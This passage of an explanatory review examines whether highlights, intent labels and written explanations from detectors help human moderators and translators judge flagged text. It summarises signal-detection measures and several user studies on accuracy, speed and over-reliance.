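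A highlighted phrase can sometimes prove that a text breaks a rule, but moderators have to read the whole text to establish that it doesn't, because a harmless highlighted phrase doesn't show that the rest is harmless. Highlights would therefore help moderators more with confirming correct flags than with clearing innocent users, except where the text is short enough to read in full anyway.

Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. An address highlighted in red is equally useful whether or not it triggered the detector. Faithful highlights may still be valuable over many cases, because moderators can learn from them what kinds of mistakes the detector makes.

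### Separating judgement from leaning

Signal detection theory provides a way to measure whether highlights improve moderators' judgement or only make them more likely to agree with the flag. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who oversee AI, with the AI's errors as the signal to detect. For a queue of flags, treating correct flags as the signal is simpler.

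Suppose each text gives the moderator a numerical impression of how strongly it seems to break the policy. Correctly flagged texts tend to give stronger impressions than wrongly flagged ones, but the two groups overlap. In the basic model, the impressions in the two groups form bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The moderator upholds a flag when the impression exceeds some cutoff, and the criterion, *c*, is the position of that cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative *c* means the moderator leans towards upholding.

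Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but researchers can estimate both quantities from the decisions. Let *H* be the share of right flags that the moderator upholds and *F* the share of wrong flags. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. With the peaks at *d′*/2 and −*d′*/2, the model gives

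*z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *d′*, and adding them gives *c*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate these and related measures.

In an invented queue of 1,000 flags, 800 are right. Without highlights, a reviewer upholds 85% of the right flags and overturns 60% of the wrong ones. With highlights, the figures are 95% and 35%. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a case where highlights improve the reviewer's judgement and the figures are 90% and 70%.

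| | No highlights | Highlights increase agreement | Highlights improve judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld (of 800) | 680 | 760 | 720 |
| Wrong flags upheld (of 200) | 80 | 130 | 60 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 800 | 830 | 860 |
| *d′* | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.81 |
| *c* | −0.39 | −1.02 | −0.38 |
| Correct decisions if only 500 flags are right | 725 | 650 | 800 |

Without highlights, for example, *z*(0.85) is 1.04 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25, so *d′* is 1.29 and *c* is −0.39.

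In the middle column, accuracy rises from 80% to 83% although *d′* barely changes. As in the earlier queue of 100 flags, the gain depends on most flags being right: if only half are, accuracy falls from 72.5% to 65%. The break-even point is the share of right flags, *p*, at which the gain on right flags equals the loss on wrong ones:

0.10 × *p* = 0.25 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.25/0.35, or about 71%.

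Leaning towards upholding flags isn't a mistake in itself. When most flags are right, a doubtful one is probably right too. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes the same point about alarms: a person should accept a signal more readily when a system has raised an alert. In the bell-curve model, the criterion that produces the most correct decisions is

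*c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*.

When 80% of flags are right and *d′* is 1.29, the best criterion is about −1.1. The reviewer without highlights was too hesitant for that queue, and the highlights happened to move the criterion close to the best value. When 50% of flags are right, the best criterion is 0, so the same shift moves the reviewer further from it. A model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly implies that a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

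Highlights don't show a reviewer what share of flags is correct, so they would move the reviewer's criterion for upholding a flag to the best value only by luck. If moderators overturn too many flags, the company could simply tell them how often the detector is right.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. In the queue with 800 correct flags, highlights prevent 80 wrongful dismissals of flags and cause 50 wrongful decisions against users. If a wrongful decision against a user does more than 1.6 times (80/50) as much harm as a wrongful dismissal, the highlights do more harm than good even though accuracy rises.

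A lower *c* could mean that the reviewer started to accept weaker evidence, or that the red words made every text look worse while the reviewer's standard stayed the same. Both produce the same numbers, but they might need different remedies, since a reminder about standards of evidence would do little for a reviewer whose standards haven't changed.

Advice can shift the criterion (*c*) without changing sensitivity (*d′*). In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. *c* was 0.19 lower among people who received recommendations from a simulated AI system than among people who had no help, and 0.34 lower when the recommendations came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. Neither *d′* nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity,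 but their knowledge did not affect the criterion, so advice may shift experienced moderators' criterion too.

The task was a word puzzle in which the AI system could recommend either answer, so a lower *c* meant that participants said "yes, the theme is there" more readily, not necessarily that they agreed with the system more. In a moderation queue, saying "yes, this is a violation" also means agreeing with the system, because every flag suggests a violation.

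More explanation can reduce agreement. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another system's restaurant recommendations, some with a written account of how the system had supposedly checked its work. The models caught almost every bad recommendation with or without the account. But as the account grew more detailed, the most affected model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude models barely changed.

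A longer explanation makes more claims, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a checker may treat a claim as wrong if they can't confirm it. It is unclear whether people react this way to highlighted words, but if they do, long highlights full of harmless words could make moderators overturn more flags, including correct ones.

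## Experiments with toxic and hateful posts

Researchers have run two main experiments on whether highlighted words help people judge abusive posts, and the results conflict. In one, highlighting words in red saved people about two seconds per comment and left their accuracy unchanged. In the other, highlights with labels for the writer's hostile intent raised accuracy by 12 percentage points but slowed people down. Nearly all participants in both experiments were crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) who judged single posts without the surrounding conversation.

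### Plain red words

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Because people disagree about what is toxic, the researchers based the correct answers on the judgments of 108 crowd workers. They showed these workers 96 comments, in two sets of 48, and recorded what share of them called each comment toxic. They then asked 480 other workers to predict that share by choosing one of four ranges: 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%. Each of the 480 judged 48 comments and earned a five-cent bonus for every correct answer.

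The highlights came from a detector that selects words and then scores the comment using only those words. It was trained to select every toxic word, so comments it scored as harmless had few or no words highlighted in red.

Carton and colleagues wanted to test whether highlights help people catch a detector's mistakes. Their detector chose the correct range for 86% of ordinary comments, so they deliberately picked many that it got wrong. On the final sample, it was right only 37.5% of the time. They warned the workers who saw its predictions that it was "not entirely reliable".

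Six groups of 80 workers saw different versions of the screen.

| What the workers saw | Correct | Same answer as the detector | Answer too low | Answer too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
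| Prediction and the single most telling passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and toxic keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Adding highlights to the prediction changed accuracy from 52.5% to 52.4%. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

Workers who saw the prediction agreed with the detector more often. Their accuracy rose on comments that the detector had judged correctly and fell on those it had misjudged. Highlighting words in red barely changed overall agreement, whether or not workers saw the prediction.

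However, that average combines two opposite effects. Highlights made workers less likely to agree with the detector when it predicted that a comment was toxic, and more likely to agree when it predicted that a comment was harmless. Comments predicted to be harmless had little or no red highlighting, and workers apparently took this as a sign that the comment was harmless, whereas they questioned the red words they did see.

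Highlights also shifted errors toward answers that were too low. Among workers who saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of answers that were too low from 27.6% to 35.3% and cut the share that were too high from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were statistically significant. When workers also saw the prediction, the changes were smaller and not significant.

Carton and colleagues call these errors false negatives and false positives, but they differ from a moderator's mistakes about flags. The two columns together include every wrong answer, and a worker who chose 50–75% when the truth was 75–100% is counted as missing toxicity. The figures therefore can't be converted into *d′* and *c*, though they suggest that highlights made people lean towards lower ratings.

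Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted text and neglected the rest, which sometimes contained evidence of toxicity. This would be an omission error like those in the flight experiment. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't track where people looked. Workers may instead have read every word and treated the absence of red as the detector's prediction that the text wasn't toxic.

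If people neglect unmarked text, a moderator could miss a second violation or a message that clears the user, such as the one about the chilli contest. If they instead take the absence of red to mean that a text is harmless, the problem would mostly disappear in a review queue, where nearly every text has some red in it. The more relevant result would then be that workers agreed less with toxic predictions when they saw highlights. This would help if they were rejecting mainly wrong predictions, but Carton and colleagues don't report whether they were.

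Showing the prediction with highlights would also save only about four minutes at most per 1,000 comments compared with showing the comment alone. It would save about 32 minutes compared with showing the prediction without highlights. Carton and colleagues suggest that workers spent extra time reconciling the prediction with their own opinion, and that highlights helped them decide faster whether to believe it. They add that if speed doesn't matter, it may sometimes be better to leave out the highlights and make people resolve disagreements with the prediction themselves.

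The keyword highlights, which marked certain words regardless of context, did about as well as those from the more sophisticated detector. But the detector predicted that about half the comments were harmless, and these had little highlighting in any version, so the experiment wasn't a strong comparison of the highlighting methods.

*Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2024) found that showing people a heatmap, a word list or both did not significantly change how they rated sentences for racism or misogyny. The experiment asked 114 people how far they agreed that each of 20 sentences was racist or misogynistic, then asked again with one of the three displays on the screen. Each display was shown to a third of the people. The heatmaps were made with integrated gradients, and the lists contained words that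 the detector generally associated with such hate.

This is weaker evidence than Carton's. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a large effect, and people who have just rated a sentence may be reluctant to contradict themselves. Many of the sentences were also so blatant that participants didn't need help. Some participants noticed faults in the heatmaps. One found the highlighting "strangely unfocused", and another pointed out that the detector had missed the racial meaning of "big lipped". The study didn't test whether noticing these faults led to more accurate judgments.

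People often like highlights even without evidence that they improve decisions. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), eight of ten moderators who tried a tool for navigating online discussions liked its highlighting, mainly for efficiency, but the study didn't time them. Participants in *Explaining in context* (2026), an eye-tracking study of Arabic hate speech detection, rated highlighted text as more informative than several other kinds of explanation. Software teams have a similar tool that marks toxic words in comments on code, but *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of such tools, found no controlled study in that field of how marking words affects reviewers' speed or decisions.

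### Highlights that name the writer's intent

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that carry more information. Their software marks passages that express one of five hostile intents, such as to threaten or demean, and labels each passage with its intent. For example, it might mark "they should be afraid to leave the house" and label it a threat. To build the software, the researchers had GPT-4o mark passages in a large set of posts and trained a smaller model to do the same. A second kind of highlight marks references to social groups, whether neutral or insulting.

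The researchers recruited 100 people through Clickworker, a crowdwork site, and each judged about 63 posts as hateful or not. The posts came from a collection that includes both explicit hate and implicit hate, which is hostility expressed indirectly, without obvious slurs.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per post | Rated helpfulness of highlights (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.0 | |
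| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random words highlighted instead | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random words highlighted instead | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Detector's probability that the post is hateful | 71% | 31.8 | |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 | |

The paper reports that intent highlights helped people outperform the detector by 12.9%. This figure is relative to the detector's accuracy. The detector was right 70% of the time and people with intent highlights 79%, a lead of nine percentage points.

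The random highlights are placebo highlights, which colour words without regard to the detector's scores. People were no more accurate with them than with no highlights, so the gain from intent highlights didn't come simply from having colour on the screen. People also took 11 seconds longer with placebo highlights, perhaps because they tried to make sense of the highlighting. Some of the extra time in every highlighted version may have gone into rating how helpful the highlights were, which people who saw only the post didn't have to do. Intent highlights themselves may therefore slow people down by less than the six seconds in the table.

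People also rated random highlights much less helpful than real ones, but those shown a probability rated the detector's certainty about the same whether the values were real (3.08) or random (3.12). A badly placed highlight is easier to recognise as wrong than a bad number, because the reader can compare it with the text.

People probably didn't reach 79% just by following the detector. They were right 67% of the time on their own, and the detector was right 70% of the time. Someone who followed the detector on some posts and their own judgment on others, without knowing which was more reliable for each post, would score between 67% and 70% on average. To reach 79%, people had to combine the two more selectively, unless the intent highlights were more accurate than the detector. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how often posts with intent highlights were hateful.

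They also don't report results separately for posts that the machine got right and wrong, or for hateful and harmless posts. The gain could therefore partly reflect people becoming more willing to call posts hateful. Suppose half the posts were hateful, and people without highlights recognised 37% of these and wrongly called 2.5% of the harmless ones hateful, making them right about 67% of the time. If highlights raised those figures to 79% and 21%, accuracy would rise to 79%, although *d′* would stay at about 1.6. This is an extreme example, but people often miss implicit hate, and a label such as "threat" could make them less hesitant to call a post hateful.

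The choice of posts may have favoured the highlights as well. Five senior moderators selected posts from a collection that the software had already tagged, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed, which removed the disputed cases. If the moderators could see the tags while choosing, they may also have preferred posts with sensible tags.

The paper's appendix describes the participants as professional moderators, but the main text says only that they were recruited through Clickworker, with requirements for age, sex, language and country. So it's safer to treat the results as evidence about crowd workers.

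### The label and its position

An intent highlight directs a reader to a passage and explains what is wrong with it. Carvallo's experiment can't show which of these helped. The paper doesn't say whether the random words carried intent labels. If they did, the labels were on the wrong words. If they didn't, the comparison changed both where the colour appeared and whether there was a label.

Group highlights also had labels and marked relevant words, but accuracy with them was 68%, only one point higher than with no highlights. Both hateful and harmless posts mention social groups, so knowing which group a post mentions is weak evidence of whether it is hateful. A threat against a group is much stronger evidence. This suggests that the meaning of the label matters, although intent highlights also mark different words from group highlights, which may have contributed to the difference in accuracy.

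Suggested labels can influence people even when no words in the text are marked. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers assign themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw a list of themes that a language model had suggested, and others saw the suggested answers already highlighted on the form. Both groups adopted many of the suggestions, and their labels differed significantly from those of people who had no help.

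People took longer with suggestions. They averaged 78 seconds per excerpt when they saw a list and 66 when the answers were already highlighted, compared with 54 without suggestions. As in Carvallo's study, part of the difference may be due to an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People who had help felt more confident and believed they understood the task better.

The themes were open to interpretation, so Schroeder and colleagues couldn't tell whether the suggestions made people more accurate. But they found that the language model scored better when they tested it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, because those people had copied some of its answers. A company could likewise overestimate how good its detector is if it tests the detector against the decisions of moderators who have seen the detector's labels.

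If the labels produced most of the gain in Carvallo's experiment, a review tool might do almost as well by printing "possible threat" above a post without colouring any words. Testing this would require one group that sees only the labels and another that sees only the marked passages, and Carvallo and colleagues had neither group.

### Explanations in words

Unlike a label, a written explanation can describe an insult that the post only implies. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations with 454 crowd workers. In one post from the study, the writer asks someone to let a boy carry an object because it's "too heavy for you". The explanation names women as the target and points out the implication that they are physically weak.

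The workers judged 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were toxic in ways that people might overlook, and ten were harmless but looked toxic, often because of swearing. For each post, workers chose among four options, from allowing it to blocking it for everyone. Some workers saw only the name of the targeted group, some saw a full explanation written by GPT-3.5, and some saw one written by the researchers, whom the paper calls experts.

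| Help | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts | All posts | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% | 10.6 |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% | 14.6 |
| Machine explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% | 15.0 |
| Expert explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 14.9 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and machine explanations raised it by 2.4. But machine explanations also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on harmless posts that look toxic, so they didn't change overall accuracy. Naming only the targeted group didn't improve overall accuracy either, which matches the result for Carvallo's group highlights.

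The harmless posts are particularly relevant to moderators because they resemble the posts that detectors wrongly flag. One is an angry complaint, with swearing, about a rainy autumn. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that offensive posts that didn't attack a protected group made up 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores, averaged across languages. A loss of 2.1 points may be due to chance, but human review should protect the innocent users who write harmless posts.

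The machine explanations were right about only 60% of the subtly toxic posts, compared with 90% of the harmless posts that look toxic. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site "are the same website", implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Workers who saw this explanation judged the post correctly 39.8% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw no explanation. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly identified 80% of the subtly toxic posts.

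The expert explanations were always correct, so they show what an ideal explainer might achieve. Yet when the researchers reduced the four options to toxic or not toxic, workers with expert explanations judged only 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, so people clearly don't accept every explanation they read. Zhang and colleagues also report that median times were about four seconds longer in all three groups that received explanations.

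Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, deliberately created wrong explanations by telling GPT-3 to argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it wasn't. They recruited 2,400 people to rate how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5, some without an explanation and others after reading one or both arguments.

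One tweet began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting". GPT-3 generated an argument that the tweet was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology, although the writer wanted Nazis banned. Without an explanation, three people rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others, who read that argument, rated it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the majority verdict from harmless to hateful.

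The average score for harmless tweets rose from 3.16 without an explanation to 3.64 with a short explanation that described them as hateful. The average score for hateful tweets fell from 3.96 to 3.57 with a short explanation that described them as harmless. Both changes were statistically significant.

Wrong explanations that reasoned step by step were less persuasive, and neither kind changed the average score significantly. The extra steps may have made the weak reasoning easier to notice. Giving readers more to check can make them more sceptical, much as the language models rejected restaurant recommendations when the explanations got longer.

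Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority verdict differed from that of people who saw no explanation. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, a study of professional moderators, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) point out that crowd workers often change their minds about toxicity without any new information, so some of the 20% may be ordinary inconsistency. But random changes of mind wouldn't consistently move scores toward the explanation, so the changes in the averages are stronger evidence that wrong explanations persuade people.

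Wrong explanations can also be well written. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators reviewed explanations that Claude and Llama-based models wrote for hate-speech flags. The explanations of wrong flags got lower marks for content but were often still acceptably fluent, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The annotators were looking for faults because they had to assess each explanation's quality, and a moderator working through a queue may not look as carefully.

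### Showing the case against the flag

Wang's experiment also tested a possible remedy, which was to show people arguments both for and against calling a tweet hateful. Average scores then stayed close to those without any explanation. Pairs of short arguments still led to many changed verdicts, while step-by-step pairs led to fewer. But the step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who got them didn't scroll down far enough to read everything. Excluding those people reduced the number of changed verdicts further. Moderators who read only the first argument in this format would see only the case for calling the tweet hateful.

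A newer experiment gives stronger evidence for showing both sides. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied how AI could help with these reports. They gave 450 people in Germany a mock social media feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked which legal provision each illegal post violated. Some people got a single highlighted suggestion with a reason, some got arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest got no help. For everyone who got help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

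| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% correct | 46.0% correct |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% correct | 74.0% correct |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides were right 28 percentage points more often than those who saw a single suggestion, even though the wrong provision came with the strongest supporting arguments. When the AI was right, they were right 4.7 points less often, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If we take these percentages at face value, the single suggestion produces more correct answers only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

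When the AI was right, the median decision time was 236 seconds for people reading both sides, compared with 204 seconds with the single suggestion. The most harmful errors were those in which the AI recommended a provision closely related to the correct one. People found it easier to reject a suggestion unrelated to the post.

Sekwenz and colleagues asked people to choose between laws, whereas a moderator often has to decide whether there is any violation. They also excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so their results don't show whether presenting arguments on both sides protects users whose posts are harmless. Still, the experiment separates the effects of correct and incorrect advice, which Carvallo's results don't, and it shows how much a one-sided display can harm people's decisions when the machine is wrong.

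Highlights could also show both sides, with a second colour for evidence that clears the user, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Why the two main experiments disagree

Carton's workers had to predict how many other people would call a comment toxic. Even if they found every insult, they still had to guess whether 40% or 60% of readers would object, and highlighting words in red helps little with that. Carvallo's participants had to decide whether a post was hateful, and seeing a passage correctly labelled as a threat is almost enough to decide that. A moderator's decision is closer to Carvallo's task, although the moderator applies a written policy and usually has more context.

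The samples also differed. Carton and colleagues chose comments that their detector often got wrong, and the same detector produced the main highlights, so its mistakes often affected them. A toxic comment that it had missed might have no red at all. Senior moderators mostly agreed on Carvallo's posts, and the detector in that study classified 70% of them correctly. If a company's software settles the clear cases before human review, moderators will see many disputed posts like those Carvallo and colleagues removed. But Carton's detector was wrong more often than most companies would probably accept, so neither sample closely resembles a real queue.

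The most important difference is probably the information in the highlights. An openly insulting comment is easy to recognise without red words, but implicit hate can look innocent until someone explains what it means, and intent labels give part of that explanation. The BiasX results support this account, because expert explanations helped with subtle posts but made no clear difference on easy ones, and just naming the targeted group didn't help overall. However, the two main experiments differed in so many ways that we can't tell from them how much the labels contributed.

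Even if correct labels help moderators, a wrong label may do more harm than a wrong highlight without one. If "destroy him" in the chilli prompt is only coloured red, the moderator still has to decide what the words mean. If the software also labels them "threat", it supplies the wrong interpretation, much as GPT-3 did for the tweet about banning Nazis. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how people did when the labels were wrong, so their 79% doesn't show how well such labels would protect users whose messages a detector has misunderstood.

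## Experiments with professional reviewers

Professionals know the rules they apply much better than crowd workers, so they should need less help from highlights and catch more of the software's mistakes. But they work quickly through many similar texts, which could tempt them to use highlights as a shortcut. The most relevant experiment tested content moderators at Snapchat. Further evidence comes from translators and lawyers, who also search texts for the passages that matter, although most of them weren't deciding whether to uphold a flag.

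### Labelled spans at Snapchat

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. For a third of the posts, they saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, written in general terms. For the rest, they saw coloured spans of text with labels that explained how the rule applied. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be labelled as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

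| What moderators saw with the post | Average change in time per post | Moderators who got faster | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | +0.02 seconds | 5 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Labelled spans | −1.34 seconds | 9 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

The last two columns count only statistically significant changes. Moderators took about 18 seconds per post, and the spans cut that by 7.4%, or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. The differences between moderators were much larger. Without help, the fastest averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest 45.

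All three moderators who slowed down with the spans had seen them in their first block of 800 posts. About half of the 25 moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually review, for example in slang and topics, so some probably spent the first block getting used to the material. The researchers varied the order of the blocks, which makes the average more reliable than the results for individual moderators.

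In the experiment by Carvallo and colleagues, similar labels had the opposite effect on crowd workers, making them more accurate but slower. A crowd worker can learn from a label why a post is hateful, but a trained moderator usually knows this already, so the spans may mainly help moderators find the passage. The result for the policy text supports this explanation, because the text named the rule without marking any words and saved no time. But moderators also had to read that extra text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing where the passage is.

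### Accuracy when most flags are right

The experiment used spans marked by people instead of a detector's output, so it tested what good highlights could do. The best published model for the task had an F1 score of only 0.53, and Calabrese and colleagues didn't want its mistakes to obscure the value of correct spans. Newer models would probably do better.

Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of help. However, 90% of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who upheld every flag would have scored 90%. The moderators' scores without help ranged from 73% to 92%. Some decisions counted as errors may have been correct, since they were scored against crowd workers' labels adapted to Snapchat's policy.

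Overall accuracy on this mix of posts could hide a rise in wrongly upheld flags, but the researchers also looked at the harmless posts separately. Each moderator saw 80 of them with misleading spans, made by marking innocent words or removing a mark that cleared the writer. One post read "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The original annotation labelled "Shut up" as disagreement with the insult. Without that label, the spans showed only an attack on women, much as the red words in the chilli prompt show only a threat.

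Accuracy on these harmless posts didn't change significantly, and neither did accuracy on 80 violations with wrong spans. This is the most direct evidence that professional moderators can resist highlights that support a wrong flag. It isn't conclusive, because the paper charts these results without giving the averages or how large a change the test could have missed. The task was also easier than many real cases. The posts were short, and "Shut up" was right next to the highlighted insult, so moderators didn't have to search earlier messages for the evidence that cleared the writer.

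### Translators correcting marked errors

Translators often correct the output of translation software, and some tools highlight words that are probably wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested such highlights on 24 professionals, half of them translating from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The texts were social media posts and medical abstracts. In each language, three translators saw no highlights, and three saw each of the following kinds:

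- Human highlights marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed when they corrected the same text.
- Detector highlights came from a model trained on errors that people had marked.
- Uncertainty highlights marked words whose probability varied most when the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers and a missing "no". Other translators then counted the errors left in a random sample of the corrected text.

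| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Human | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

The paper reports that translators with highlights corrected "16-20% more" of the planted errors, but the increase is in percentage points. It is 16 to 19 points, or over a third more corrections than without highlights. Six translators and 13 errors give 78 chances to make a correction in each row, so the gain is 13 to 15 extra corrections.

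Translators didn't always correct the errors that were highlighted. The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages, but translators left 40% of them in the text. One planted error turned "no significant differences were found" into its opposite. Three of the six translators without highlights corrected it, compared with two of the six who saw it highlighted for uncertainty.

Results were mixed for errors that weren't highlighted. The detector missed a planted addition in both languages. All six translators without highlights removed it, but only three of the six with detector highlights did, as we would expect if people neglect unmarked text. Yet no translator without highlights corrected one wrong acronym, while more than half of those with human highlights did, though it wasn't highlighted for them. A second wrong acronym in the same passage was highlighted in the Dutch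 version and may have alerted some of them to the first. With six people per group, results for single errors may also be due to chance.

The last two columns of the table are less encouraging. In four of the six groups with highlights, more major errors remained than in the group without them. Human highlights worked very well in Italian and badly in Dutch, and uncertainty highlights did the reverse. Each figure is an average for only three translators, so individual skill could explain much of the variation. But the planted errors alone would have made the highlights look too effective. Researchers had inserted them by hand, so the translation model likely assigned them low probabilities, which would make them easier to highlight than the model's own mistakes.

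No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. The researchers compared the translators' work with a later session in which nobody saw highlights. About two-thirds of those who had seen highlights had been slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long. The same proportion had been faster with them on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that checking a highlighted medical term can take a long time, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix. They also write that highlights significantly increased the Italian translators' speed, but the corresponding terms in their statistical model of editing time are positive, which would mean slower work.

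### Good highlights or obedience

When translators edit highlighted words more often than others, the highlights may mark real errors, or the translators may be changing words because they are highlighted. Sarti and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had never seen them, a method they call projection.

Let *P*(*E* | *H*) be the share of highlighted characters that translators edit, and *P*(*E* | not *H*) the share of other characters that they edit. The ratio

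Λ = *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)

measures how strongly the edits concentrate on the highlights. The researchers first calculate it for translators who saw the highlights. They then calculate it again with the same highlights but with the edits of the translators who saw none. If Λ is still well above 1, the highlights mark places that professionals would have changed anyway. Highlights on random words provide a baseline, and their ratio was 1.2 in Italian and 1.1 in Dutch.

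These are the results for the human highlights. The column for other characters follows from the share of highlighted characters edited and the ratio.

| | Highlighted characters edited | Other characters edited | Ratio Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, translators saw the highlights | 37% | 8% | 4.6 |
| Italian, translators didn't see them | 18% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Dutch, translators saw the highlights | 26% | 6% | 4.3 |
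| Dutch, translators didn't see them | 28% | 11% | 2.5 |

In both languages, translators who hadn't seen the highlights still edited the highlighted text much more than the rest, so the highlights marked real problems. Seeing the highlights affected translators differently in the two languages. Italian translators who saw them edited about twice as much of the highlighted text as those who didn't, but they also edited more of the other text. They seem to have become more willing to make changes everywhere, like a moderator whose criterion shifts towards upholding flags.

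Dutch translators edited about the same share of the highlighted text whether or not they saw the highlights, but those who saw them edited only about half as much of the remaining text. This drop raised Λ, the ratio of the two shares, from 2.5 to 4.3, though Λ alone wouldn't have shown where the change came from. The drop fits the theory that highlights draw attention away from the rest of the text.

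For the detector and uncertainty highlights, the ratios were also higher in Italian when translators hadn't seen the highlights, and lower in Dutch. Sarti and colleagues suggest cultural differences may be involved. But projection compares different people, and translators vary widely in how much they edit. Of the three Dutch translators without highlights, one edited 7% of the social media text and another 32%. A single heavy editor could account for much of the apparent neglect in the Dutch group.

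Projection also treats the unaided translators' edits as a guide to where the problems are, although these translators corrected fewer than half of the planted errors. A highlight on an error they all missed would count against the highlights.

Researchers could use the same method in moderation by asking moderators who see no highlights to mark the words that decided each case. Comparing a detector's highlights with those marks would show whether the detector highlights the words that professionals rely on. This would be especially useful for text flagged by mistake, where the deciding words may be ones that clear the user.

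### What expertise changes

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, measured obedience more directly by giving professional translators marks that were almost certainly wrong. The 18 translators reviewed errors that another person or an AI system had already marked, rather than correcting the translations themselves. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. This task is close to a moderator's job of confirming or rejecting a detector's result.

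In one document per language pair, the researchers marked random words as major errors, choosing only from words that none of three earlier reviewers had marked. They mixed these false marks with real ones.

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| False marks deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
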